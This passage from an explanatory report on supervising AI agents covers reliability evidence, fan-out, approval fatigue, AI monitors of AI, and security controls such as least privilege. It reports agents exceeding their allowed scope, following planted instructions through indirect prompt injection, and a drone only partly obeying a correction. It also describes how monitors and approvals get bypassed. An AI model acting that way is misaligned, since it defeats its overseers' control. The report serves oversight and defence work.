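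The trend is better established than any single measurement. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that changing the method moved doubling times by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in the human times could make any one horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, so *On the estimation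 and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

### How many clean runs are enough

Better evidence for promotion comes from the agent's record on the job it would be doing. Suppose it has done the job *n* times under supervision without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, and each run is independent of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual method is to find the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, because any higher rate would make the record even less likely:

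(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, *p*, is about 3/*n*. To show that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 runs, a company needs about 3,000 runs without a failure.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Working days needed at 20 runs a day |
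|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | Less than 1 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1.5 |
| 300 | 1% | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 |

The first row uses the exact formula because the shortcut is inaccurate for small numbers. That row covers Claude Mythos Preview's six successes in six tries at METR's 30-hour robotics task, a record compatible with a failure rate of 39% on that task. An agent that does a job once a week would take 58 years to complete 3,000 runs. If one run fails, about 4,700 runs are needed to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

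The method works only if the runs are independent, and they often aren't. A company might collect its 3,000 runs by trying 100 different invoices 30 times each. If the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given invoice, as GPT-5 did on most of METR's tasks, the company has in effect made only 100 trials, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. The supervisors also have to notice every failure. If they notice only 80%, the company needs 3,750 clean runs to reach the same bound. Ordinary runs, however many there are, don't measure how the agent will respond to an attacker, who will look for an input that makes it fail.

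A company should not demand more evidence than the decision requires. For the small payments in the earlier example, the break-even error rate was 1.25%, and it takes about 240 error-free runs to establish that the agent's rate is below that. The company should also compare the agent with the people who do the job now. If clerks get 1 payment in 100 wrong, a company that insists on 1 in 1,000 before it gives the agent more authority may keep the worse system for months.

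### When old evidence stops counting

The 3,000 runs are evidence about one system in one set of conditions. When a developer replaces the model, those runs describe software that the company no longer uses. In one test, OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond the target they were allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. That update was an improvement, but the older model's results would have been a badly wrong estimate of the newer one's behavior, and another update could make things worse.

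Changes outside the model matter as well. A new tool gives the agent new ways to fail. Even if the agent stays the same, its old failure rate may no longer apply when a supplier changes its invoice format or the company starts buying in a country with different tax rules.

After each change, a company can replay cases saved from earlier runs on the new version and compare the results before it goes live, which is less wasteful than starting again from zero. This works well for reading and checking, where a computer can get through 3,000 stored invoices quickly. It works less well when the agent's actions affect what happens next, because stored cases don't change in response. A reasonable policy is to return the agent to a level where people approve its actions, replay the old cases, and restore its authority after a shorter trial if nothing has got worse. Companies that rent a model over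 the internet should make sure that they, not the vendor, choose when a new version takes over.

### Qualifying military agents by mission task

Nichols wants the US military to qualify agents one mission task at a time, much as it certifies units. Nichols considers the time horizon a poor basis for judging a subordinate and prefers the individual task results behind it. Claude Mythos Preview did very well at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, on tasks worth a full day of a well-paid expert's time. It also failed a code-breaking challenge that no model in METR's tests had solved. A commander who knew both results could assign it exploit writing but not code-breaking.

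Under Nichols's proposal, officials from each service would test a system on tasks specific to its mission before releasing it to a unit. For offensive cyber work, they could start with Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. If a commander later retrained the model, a technical certifying officer would have to test it again. Nichols also prefers models that units control themselves, partly because commanders can't examine or qualify a vendor's model as thoroughly. A vendor or the government can also withdraw a model, as happened in 2026 when federal agencies were ordered to stop using Anthropic's.

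Nichols would start with about half a dozen officers, each commanding a unit of agents and ten people for a year. The ten would include a certifying officer and a lawyer. The units would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use physical force. Each unit would keep records of its model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions, which anyone checking a qualification would need.

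The proposal fits the evidence that agents are reliable at some tasks and very poor at others of the same length. But Nichols's experience comes from a hobby project in which agents running in a basement buy computer hardware, and Nichols does not claim that it carries over to combat. Military tasks also come up much less often than invoices and involve an enemy who adapts. Units could run thousands of trials in simulation, but the resulting bound would apply only to the simulation.

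Nichols mainly proposes limiting the damage through restricted tools, kill switches and expendable models. In the cost model, this means lowering *H* because nobody can prove that *p* is low. The approach is sound for gathering intelligence, where a unit can discard a bad report, but much less useful for an attack.

### Taking authority away

An organisation needs far less evidence to demote an agent than to promote it. Suppose an agent was promoted after 3,000 clean runs and then fails twice in the next 100. If its true failure rate were still 1 in 1,000, the chance of two or more failures would be about 1 in 200. The manager should reduce the agent's authority at once and investigate afterwards, because a week of unnecessary approvals usually does less harm than a week of unchecked errors.

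Counting failures is too slow for a military mission, where the first failure may be the one that matters. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) therefore proposes measuring how much control people still have during the mission. Its Agentic Military AI Governance Framework combines six inputs, each scored from 0 (no control) to 1 (full control), into a Control Quality Score.

| Input | What it measures | Alert below |
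|---|---|---|
| *n*<sub>1</sub>, interpretation | How closely the agent's reading of its orders matches what the operator meant | 0.7 |
| *n*<sub>2</sub>, correction | How much the agent's behaviour changes after a correction, as a share of a target | 0.6 |
| *n*<sub>3</sub>, belief | How close the agent's confidence in key judgments is to the operator's, taking the widest gap | 0.6 |
| *n*<sub>4</sub>, irreversibility | How much remains of a budget for actions that nobody can undo | 0.3 |
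| *n*<sub>5</sub>, synchronisation | How recently the operator confirmed what the agent is doing | 0.5 |
| *n*<sub>6</sub>, swarm coherence | What share of the group responds to test commands and is following its last orders | 0.7 |

The score is the lowest of the six:

CQS = min(*n*<sub>1</sub>, *n*<sub>2</sub>, *n*<sub>3</sub>, *n*<sub>4</sub>, *n*<sub>5</sub>, *n*<sub>6</sub>)

Sahoo chose the minimum over an average so that five good inputs could not offset one bad one. For the irreversibility budget, each action has a rating from 0 (such as a database query) to 1 (such as passing on permission to fire a weapon). The ratings add up during the mission, and the commander sets the total at which the agent must stop and ask. To measure correction and coherence, the system occasionally sends "probes", small harmless orders that the agent cannot tell from real ones.

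When the score is above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander checks the agents more often and sends more probes. Between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions, and their budgets freeze. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they may only protect themselves and hold position unless a person authorises each action. Below 0.2, they enter a safe state, such as returning to base. Software outside the agent enforces the restrictions, so the agent cannot avoid them by arguing. Any score under 0.6 leads to a formal review after the mission.

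### The river-crossing scenario

Sahoo illustrates the score with eight surveillance drones watching a contested river crossing. The score starts at 0.92. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data, three drones become confident that they have found a valuable target, and the score falls to 0.64. Five minutes later, the commander orders all eight to disregard the target. One drone acknowledges the order but redirects only 40% of its sensor time. The score drops to 0.58, which restricts the whole group to reversible actions. The commander then resets that drone's beliefs about the target and blocks the false source. The score recovers to 0.71 by minute 33 and 0.86 by minute 45.

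Sahoo has not tested the score in practice. The scenario is invented, and Sahoo says the six inputs still need to be calibrated. Some of the scenario's numbers do not follow from the formulas. The irreversibility input is 0.71 in minute 33 and can only fall during a mission, so the score could not reach 0.86 unless the commander enlarged the budget, and Sahoo describes no such change.

The correction input has a similar problem, because its target is inconsistent. At the start and after the reset, the scenario uses the raw share of each correction that the drone obeyed, which implies a target of 1. For the disobedient drone, it divides a share of 0.4 by a target of 0.6 and gets 0.67, which is above the alert threshold. With a target of 1 throughout, the score in minute 28 would have been 0.40 instead of 0.58, on the edge of the next level of restriction.

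The thresholds also conflict. Once a drone has used 40% of its irreversibility budget, *n*<sub>4</sub> falls to 0.6, and any further use takes the score into the band where budgets freeze. Even a perfectly obedient drone could therefore never use most of its budget, and the dashboard's warning at 0.3 would come too late.

Even a consistent version of the score could mislead a commander. The score is the minimum of six inputs, so 0.58 could mean that one input is poor or that all six are, and the commander has to read the separate inputs too. Swarm coherence (*n*<sub>6</sub>) is a share of the group, so if one drone in eight stopped responding, it would still be 0.875, in the normal range. An unresponsive drone may be tolerable if it only carries a camera, but not if it is armed.

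The belief input measures whether the drones agree with the commander, not whether either is correct. If the false data had also fooled the commander, *n*<sub>3</sub> would have stayed high, and it would have fallen if a drone had correctly spotted something the commander doubted. A high score is useful because it shows that the drones are doing what the commander wants, but it doesn't show whether the commander wants the right thing.

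An enemy could plant suspicious data or make healthy drones look faulty, lowering the score until the framework grounds them. Sahoo calls this "denial of governance" and suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. That would make the system harder to exploit, but the commander would also find it harder to predict when the drones will stop.

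## How many agents one person can supervise

An organisation with supervised agents has to decide how many to give each supervisor. Robotics researchers call this number *fan-out*, and worked out ways to estimate it two decades before office workers had agents to supervise. It depends mainly on how long a machine can work before it needs a person and how long the person then takes to help it.

### Calculating fan-out

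Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a single robot. Its *neglect time* (NT) is how long it can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The *interaction time* (IT) is how long a person needs to get it working properly again, including the time to understand the problem. One robot therefore takes up this share of the person's time:

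IT / (NT + IT)

Fan-out (FO) is the number of these shares that fit into all of the person's time:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a software agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of review before it can go on. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is 20/2 + 1, or 11. The supervisor spends 2 minutes on each of the 11 agents and returns to the first after 22 minutes, just as it finishes its next 20-minute run.

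Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use a simpler formula, FO = AT/IT, where *activity time* (AT) is how long a robot works effectively after a command. They preferred it because neglect time was hard to measure. People often stepped in before a robot got stuck because they saw a dead end ahead or didn't trust it, so neglect times measured without a user were too long. The two formulas agree if the robot keeps working while the person deals with it, as a car does while someone steers. An agent that stops for its review has an activity time of only 20 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 10. This is also correct as a count of the agents running at any moment while the supervisor reviews the eleventh.

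Now suppose a faster model does the same job in 4 minutes, and the review still takes 2. Fan-out drops to 4/2 + 1, or 3. The supervisor completes 30 reviews an hour in both cases, so three fast agents produce as much reviewed work as 11 slow ones. The company needs fewer agents, but to complete more tasks it has to shorten the reviews or find work that can safely go unreviewed.

Olsen and Wood saw the same effect in races where groups of eight people searched a simulated maze for ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, far more than anyone could keep busy, and the researchers measured the average number working. With robots that could bounce off obstacles, raising the speed setting from 3 to 15 cut that average from 4.44 to 1.62.

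Smarter robots increased the number one person could keep going, from 1.46 when the robots stopped at every obstacle to 5.11 when they could plan a way round. In a maze with fewer obstacles, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.09. On a smaller display that forced people to scroll, it fell to 3.97. A vendor's claim that one person can run 20 agents therefore means little unless the vendor specifies the job and the display. A better AI model can also raise the number of agents one person can supervise by taking on longer jobs between reviews, or lower it by finishing the same jobs sooner.

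### Waiting and unnoticed problems

Both formulas assume that the supervisor turns to each agent the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added a waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each of the slow agents waits 2 minutes before its review begins, fan-out falls from 11 to 6 (20/4 + 1). For the fast agents, it falls from 3 to 2.

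A machine may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because the supervisor hasn't noticed that anything is wrong. To measure both kinds of delay, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each direct four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. Nine of the 12 had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in the field. Each did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Each participant used one of four versions of the software. The simplest showed a table of times, and the most automated armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

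Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in a queue, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Once Cummings and Mitchell included the waits, the number of drones one person could be expected to handle fell by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop was with the most automated version, which left operators the least to do. Another version warned of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule, but its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help.

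Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The formula is also rough because it adds all the time a drone spends in a queue, when the operator is working on another drone. This counts some minutes twice and can make the answer too low where queues cause most of the waiting. All these formulas also assume separate machines that each need their own instructions, so trials in which one operator commands a drone swarm as a group don't contradict them.

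### How a backlog builds up

An agent that stops until someone reviews its work can't create much of a backlog, but agents that keep working, or start a new job whenever a customer writes in, can create a very large one. Suppose they produce 33 items an hour and the supervisor can review 30. The backlog grows by 3 items an hour, reaching 24 by the end of an eight-hour day and 120 by the end of a five-day week. It will keep growing without limit as long as work arrives faster than the supervisor can review it. The same arithmetic applies to the institutes that test new AI models.

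Delays become long well before that point, because work doesn't arrive evenly and some items take longer than others. A supervisor can't save up the free minutes of a quiet spell for the next rush. In the standard model of a queue with one reviewer, random arrivals and widely varying review times, the average wait is:

wait = (share of time busy ÷ share of time free) × average review time

With reviews that take 2 minutes on average, the waits are as follows:

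| Items arriving per hour | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 21 | 70% | 5 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 28.5 | 95% | 38 minutes |
| 29.7 | 99% | 3 hours 18 minutes |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Increasing the load from 24 to 27 items an hour more than doubles the wait. The model overestimates the wait when work arrives at a steady pace, and underestimates it if a shared fault makes all the agents ask for help at once.

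Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. A fan-out of 11 leaves the supervisor in the first example no free time. Under a 70% limit, that supervisor could supervise seven agents, which would need 14 minutes of attention in every 22. An eighth would raise the supervisor's busy time to 73%.

In practice, a backlog seldom grows indefinitely, because supervisors start to hurry. If 60 items arrive each hour and the supervisor spends one minute on each instead of two, the queue stops growing, but much of the value of checking is lost. A manager who looks only at the queue's length would think all was well. It is safer to have the agents stop taking new jobs once the backlog reaches a set size. The company loses some output, but the supervisor is under less pressure to skim.

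### How well people watch

Giving a supervisor less to do doesn't solve the problem either, because people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. In experiments on radar watchkeeping in the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people missed more signals after about half an hour. Psychologists call this loss of vigilance, and it particularly affects supervisors of reliable agents because they go longer without seeing an error.

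Automation bias is a separate weakness, because even an alert person can defer to the machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied this in a military setting with about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI program or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right or wrong, and whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

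People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge makes them more discerning. Participants also switched more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and could see less of the aircraft. Describing the AI as thoroughly tested rather than still in testing made people follow it only about 2 percentage points more often, so a warning label is probably a weak safeguard.

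The switching rate is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it counts good and bad advice alike. Someone who drops a wrong answer after correct advice has used the AI well. On average, participants got only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The participants were also members of the public, and few scored near the top of the knowledge scale, so the 16% figure is the least certain of the three. The study is good evidence that people's reliance on AI varies with their experience and the difficulty of the task, but it doesn't show how often a trained operator would accept a machine's wrong advice. Real operators have done so, and Horowitz and Kahn count reliance on automated settings among the causes of the fatal Patriot missile accidents of 2003.

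### What users of coding agents do

Studies of coding agents now have much larger samples, drawn from people doing their ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default then required the user's approval for each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%.

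Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.) Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users supervise differently, approving fewer steps beforehand and intervening when something goes wrong. The figures fit this move from human in the loop to human on the loop. But users can interrupt only for problems they notice, and some interruptions had little to do with errors. In 17% of all interruptions, the user complained that Claude was slow, had stopped responding or was doing too much.

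The median turn lasted 45 seconds. If a user needs 15 seconds to look at the result, fan-out, the number of agents one person can supervise, is 45/15 + 1, or 4, so people who do short tasks with an agent can't supervise many at once. Fan-out can be higher for the longest turns, which have grown longer. In early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, while the equivalent figure the previous autumn was under 25 minutes.

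A supervisor can look after more agents if the agents ask for help when they need it, because most of the waiting in the drone experiment came from problems that nobody had noticed. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it. But an agent can't ask about a mistake it hasn't recognised, and Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. To test how well people review requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with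 a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. This is approval fatigue, which Feng and colleagues expected in users who have to approve an agent's decisions. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers protecting their own code may refuse more often. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the true refusal rate would have to be several times higher for such approvals to be a reliable safeguard.

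By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off Claude Code's permission requests altogether or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off. An organisation that counts these users as humans in the loop overestimates how closely it supervises its agents.

### More code than anyone can read

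Reviewing finished code poses a similar problem of volume. In the third quarter of 2026, each Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as the 2024 average, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing, as reported in 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributed in September.

If reading one engineer's daily code line by line took an hour in 2024, it would now take 45 hours at the same speed. Someone who did nothing else for eight hours a day could read only 18% of it.

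TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) calls the increase a productivity gain, but the volume of code is a poor measure of useful work. Agents tend to write long code, and some of it may be tests or routine files that need less careful reading. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact multiple. If only a tenth of the code needed close reading, one hour of reading would still become four and a half hours.

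The load has also grown quickly. As recently as June, Richmond (2026) reported in *Anthropic Technical Expert* that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, though that count may not be directly comparable with the one in the filing. Fiona Fung, who manages the Claude Code team, was already saying that "coding is no longer the bottleneck."

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The researchers conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can usefully do. Employees have responded with "meta-work", such as building tools that show what the agents are doing. Anthropic's experience is an early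 indication of what other companies may face, but it is not yet typical because Anthropic has adopted its own product far more thoroughly than most companies have.

### Making a reviewer's time go further

If people can't check everything, they can check a random sample. A supervisor who can review 30 items an hour can check 5% of an hourly output of 600. The sample gives a fair estimate of the error rate and is good at finding mistakes that an agent keeps making. If the agent makes the same mistake 59 times, the sample has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>) of including at least one case. A mistake that happens once has a 5% chance of turning up. Sampling therefore suits errors that a company can tolerate dozens of times, such as filing a support request under the wrong heading, but it doesn't protect against an agent deleting a customer's database.

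Reviewing the riskiest actions deals better with rare disasters. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that outside developers had built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, 600 actions would include about five irreversible ones, and a supervisor could review all five in ten minutes. No other method saves as much time, but this one works only if the actions are sorted correctly. Anthropic had Claude assess each action separately, so the estimate could miss harm that builds up over several steps. Checking a small random sample of the supposedly harmless actions would show whether the sorting was going wrong.

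Batching saves time in a different way, by reducing how often a supervisor has to choose what to look at and remember what the agent was supposed to be doing. Olsen and Wood count both as part of interaction time. If they take one minute of a two-minute review, a supervisor who reviews five related items together needs 6 minutes instead of 10, and can review 50 items an hour instead of 30. However, the earlier items have to wait for the batch to fill, and supervisors are more likely to skim a long batch. Batching is therefore a poor choice for urgent items or actions that take effect before the review.

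A plan is also a batch, because one decision covers many steps. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of its requests for permission, which suggests that they read the plans. They may often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they spotted a danger, and approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. But reviewing one plan is probably a better use of a developer's attention than reviewing the fiftieth request to run a command.

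Ordinary software can do some of the checking without AI. A program that compares an invoice with the order and the delivery note is as accurate on the ten-thousandth invoice as on the first. Automated tests run code and compare its results with the expected ones. These checks are easy to repeat, but they catch only the errors that somebody thought to specify. If an agent writes both the code and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the code will pass. A person should therefore decide what the most important tests must check, even if an agent writes them.

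### When AI reviews AI

An AI reviewer can judge cases that no fixed rule covers. Claude Code's "auto mode" passes each action to an automated check, which blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's environment. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

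In the test with 1,053 testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The check did no worse in long sessions. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

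It also matters how many safe commands the check blocks, which Anthropic doesn't report for the test. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 commands are dangerous, and that an AI reviewer catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the safe ones. If it refers everything it flags to a person, that person sees about 209 warnings, of which 200 are false. That is far fewer than 10,000 requests, but a person who finds that 96% of the warnings are false may well start approving them automatically, which was the original problem.

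A second reviewer helps only if it catches what the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If they always miss the same ones, 10% still get through. Anthropic's test results can be used to estimate this overlap between people and the automated check. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they should have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused only 6. Evidently, some commands were hard for both to recognize as dangerous. Requiring a person to answer every request, in addition to running the check, would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

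Two AI models are likely to make more of the same mistakes than a person and a model do, especially if they are copies of the same model or were trained on similar data. They can also miss the same error because they have the same information. If an agent misreads a customer's ambiguous request, a reviewing model that sees only the agent's summary will judge the work against the wrong goal. A malicious instruction hidden in a document may mislead both models if both read it.

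A company can reduce the overlap by using a model from a different developer and by giving the reviewer the original request instead of the agent's account of it. Giving the reviewer more information can also help. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode by inserting dangerous actions into records of real coding work. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. The check then missed 7% of attacks, down from 12%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. An attacker who can keep trying may still get one through, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

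The best way to test whether reviewers share blind spots is to plant known errors in the work they check, as airports do when they add images of fake weapons to baggage scans. The company should record which errors each reviewer misses as well as how many. Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10 of 100 planted errors. A second that catches 80, including eight of those 10, is far more useful than one that catches 90 but misses the same 10, because only two errors get past both reviewers instead of 10.

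## Controls on agents that act inside a company

Even carefully chosen reviewers will miss some errors, so a company also has to limit what an agent can do when nobody catches a mistake. Most of the controls are already used in ordinary computer security, but they are harder to apply to agents because an agent can take hundreds of actions before anyone looks, and much of what it reads comes from strangers.

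Suppose the box supplier in the earlier example sends a corrected invoice for $4,000. The invoice agent has to check it, get it paid and leave a record, and different controls apply to these steps.

### Identity and permissions

The agent first logs in to the accounts system, and it should use its own account instead of the clerk's. Singapore's telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), covers such controls in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA wants each agent to have a unique identity that other systems can verify, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. (A supervising agent can't be held accountable, so the chain should end with a person.) With separate accounts, the finance manager can tell whether the agent or the clerk made a payment, and can shut out the agent without shutting out the clerk.

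An identity shows which account acted, but not who was using it. Anyone who steals the agent's access token, a string of characters that other systems accept as proof that the agent may act, can pose as the agent until the token expires. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens. Companies can also lose track of agents they no longer need, so IMDA recommends a central register. Most login systems are designed for one person per account, and they work poorly for an agent that serves several people with different permissions.

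Once the agent has logged in, its permissions determine what it can do. IMDA recommends "least privilege", meaning the minimum access the job requires, for a limited time. The invoice agent needs to read orders, delivery notes and invoices, and to prepare payments to approved suppliers. It does not need to change bank details or read personnel files, and its permission to pay can expire when the day's payment run ends. It should also have no more access than the person it is working for. Otherwise a junior clerk could use it to read documents that the clerk is not allowed to open.

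Narrow permissions limit the damage from an error or attack, but they are hard to set for open-ended work. In a draft NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and leave the question open. If the permissions are too tight, the agent keeps stopping, and busy staff may widen them and never narrow them again.

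IMDA's guide includes an example from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential valid only for that month. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a cap on the total bank transfer, set at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent sees only reference codes, so an attacker who fools the agent can't get it to reveal the salaries or bank details. The hardware also blocks any action the credential doesn't allow.

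This account comes from the company that sells the technology, and it gives no error rates. A ceiling also doesn't prevent mistakes that keep the total below it. If base salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent could accept $25,000 of false expense claims without exceeding the ceiling, as long as each claim was within its own limit.

### Why some limits have to be outside the model

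Before a payment reaches the bank, software should check it against the company's rules on approved suppliers, bank details and matching documents. Darapaneni and colleagues call this check "action control", because it determines whether the agent may make this particular payment now.

A company could instead write the same rules into the agent's instructions. This would be easier but much weaker, mainly because an attacker can hide instructions in something the agent reads, like the refund order in the citizen's complaint described earlier. This attack is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't need access to the agent. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single text. Developers can label the parts and train the model to obey only its owner, but they can't guarantee that it always will.

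IMDA describes tests that Google and three Singapore government agencies ran on agents that operate a computer through its screen. One agent's job was to check other organisations' chatbots for safety, so the testers had it talk to a malicious chatbot whose replies contained instructions. In some cases the agent went to the web address the chatbot gave it. IMDA suggests restricting the agent to a list of permitted websites and giving it better instructions. The list is the stronger control because it still works when the agent has been fooled.

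IMDA also recommends "taint tracing", which means mapping everywhere untrusted material can travel inside a system. In the invoice system, the supplier's invoice is untrusted. If the agent copies the bank details from it into the payment, whoever wrote the invoice controls where the money goes. Hidden text in the invoice can't redirect the money if the payment software instead takes the details from the company's own supplier database, even if it misleads the agent.

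However, fixed rules only stop actions that somebody thought to forbid. A false delivery note could still lead the agent to pay an approved supplier for boxes that never arrived. Rules are also poor at judging things like whether an email is threatening, and IMDA accepts that a model may do better at these. Cheng and colleagues use fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions and a language model for ambiguous ones.

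Their illustrative email agent shows where the combination can go wrong. The agent needs approval after it drafts an email, and its activity log shows a language model deciding whether a draft has been written. Ordinary software could check that. If a model decides when to ask a person, anything that misleads the model can remove the person's chance to object.

The policy check also needs a safe default. IMDA recommends refusing an action when no rule covers it or when the person who should approve it can't be reached. This sometimes delays legitimate payments.

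### Approvals and spending limits

The $4,000 payment passes the policy check but exceeds the $1,000 that the agent may pay without approval, so it goes to the clerk. IMDA suggests requiring approval for actions that are irreversible, high-stakes or unusual, such as a delivery route twice the normal length. It wants requests to be short and to state the risk. Approval catches errors that no rule describes, but approvers stop reading requests when they get too many. IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject requests and how quickly they answer.

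An approval should cover one exact action. If an agent can change the amount or the bank account after a clerk approves a payment, the approval doesn't cover the payment actually made. Lasting approvals are even riskier. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a type of command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy therefore checks each command again as it runs. For example, if a developer has allowed it to fetch documentation from a website, and a later command that does so also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can ask for fresh approval.

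Limits on spending and speed are useful when other controls fail. An agent with a $1,000 limit on each payment and no daily limit could make a payment every minute and send nearly $480,000 in an eight-hour day. A daily limit would cut the largest possible loss to $10,000 a day if it were set at that amount. It would also block legitimate payments at the end of a busy month, so someone has to be able to raise it, and that person becomes a target for fraud.

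Limits on repetition work in the same way. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, has an agent that fills in security questionnaires for a financial institution. Two automated checks assess each answer, and the software ends the run if the agent hasn't passed both within three attempts. Without such a limit, an agent can keep using computing time on a question it can't answer.

### Testing, records and recovery

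Before the invoice agent handles real money, the company should run it in a separate environment with invented suppliers and a simulated bank. Mistakes there lose no real money, so testers can try things that would be reckless elsewhere, such as telling the agent to pay a supplier who isn't on the list. The separation fails if the test copy contains a working password for the real bank. Testers will also overestimate the agent's reliability if the test invoices are tidier than real ones.

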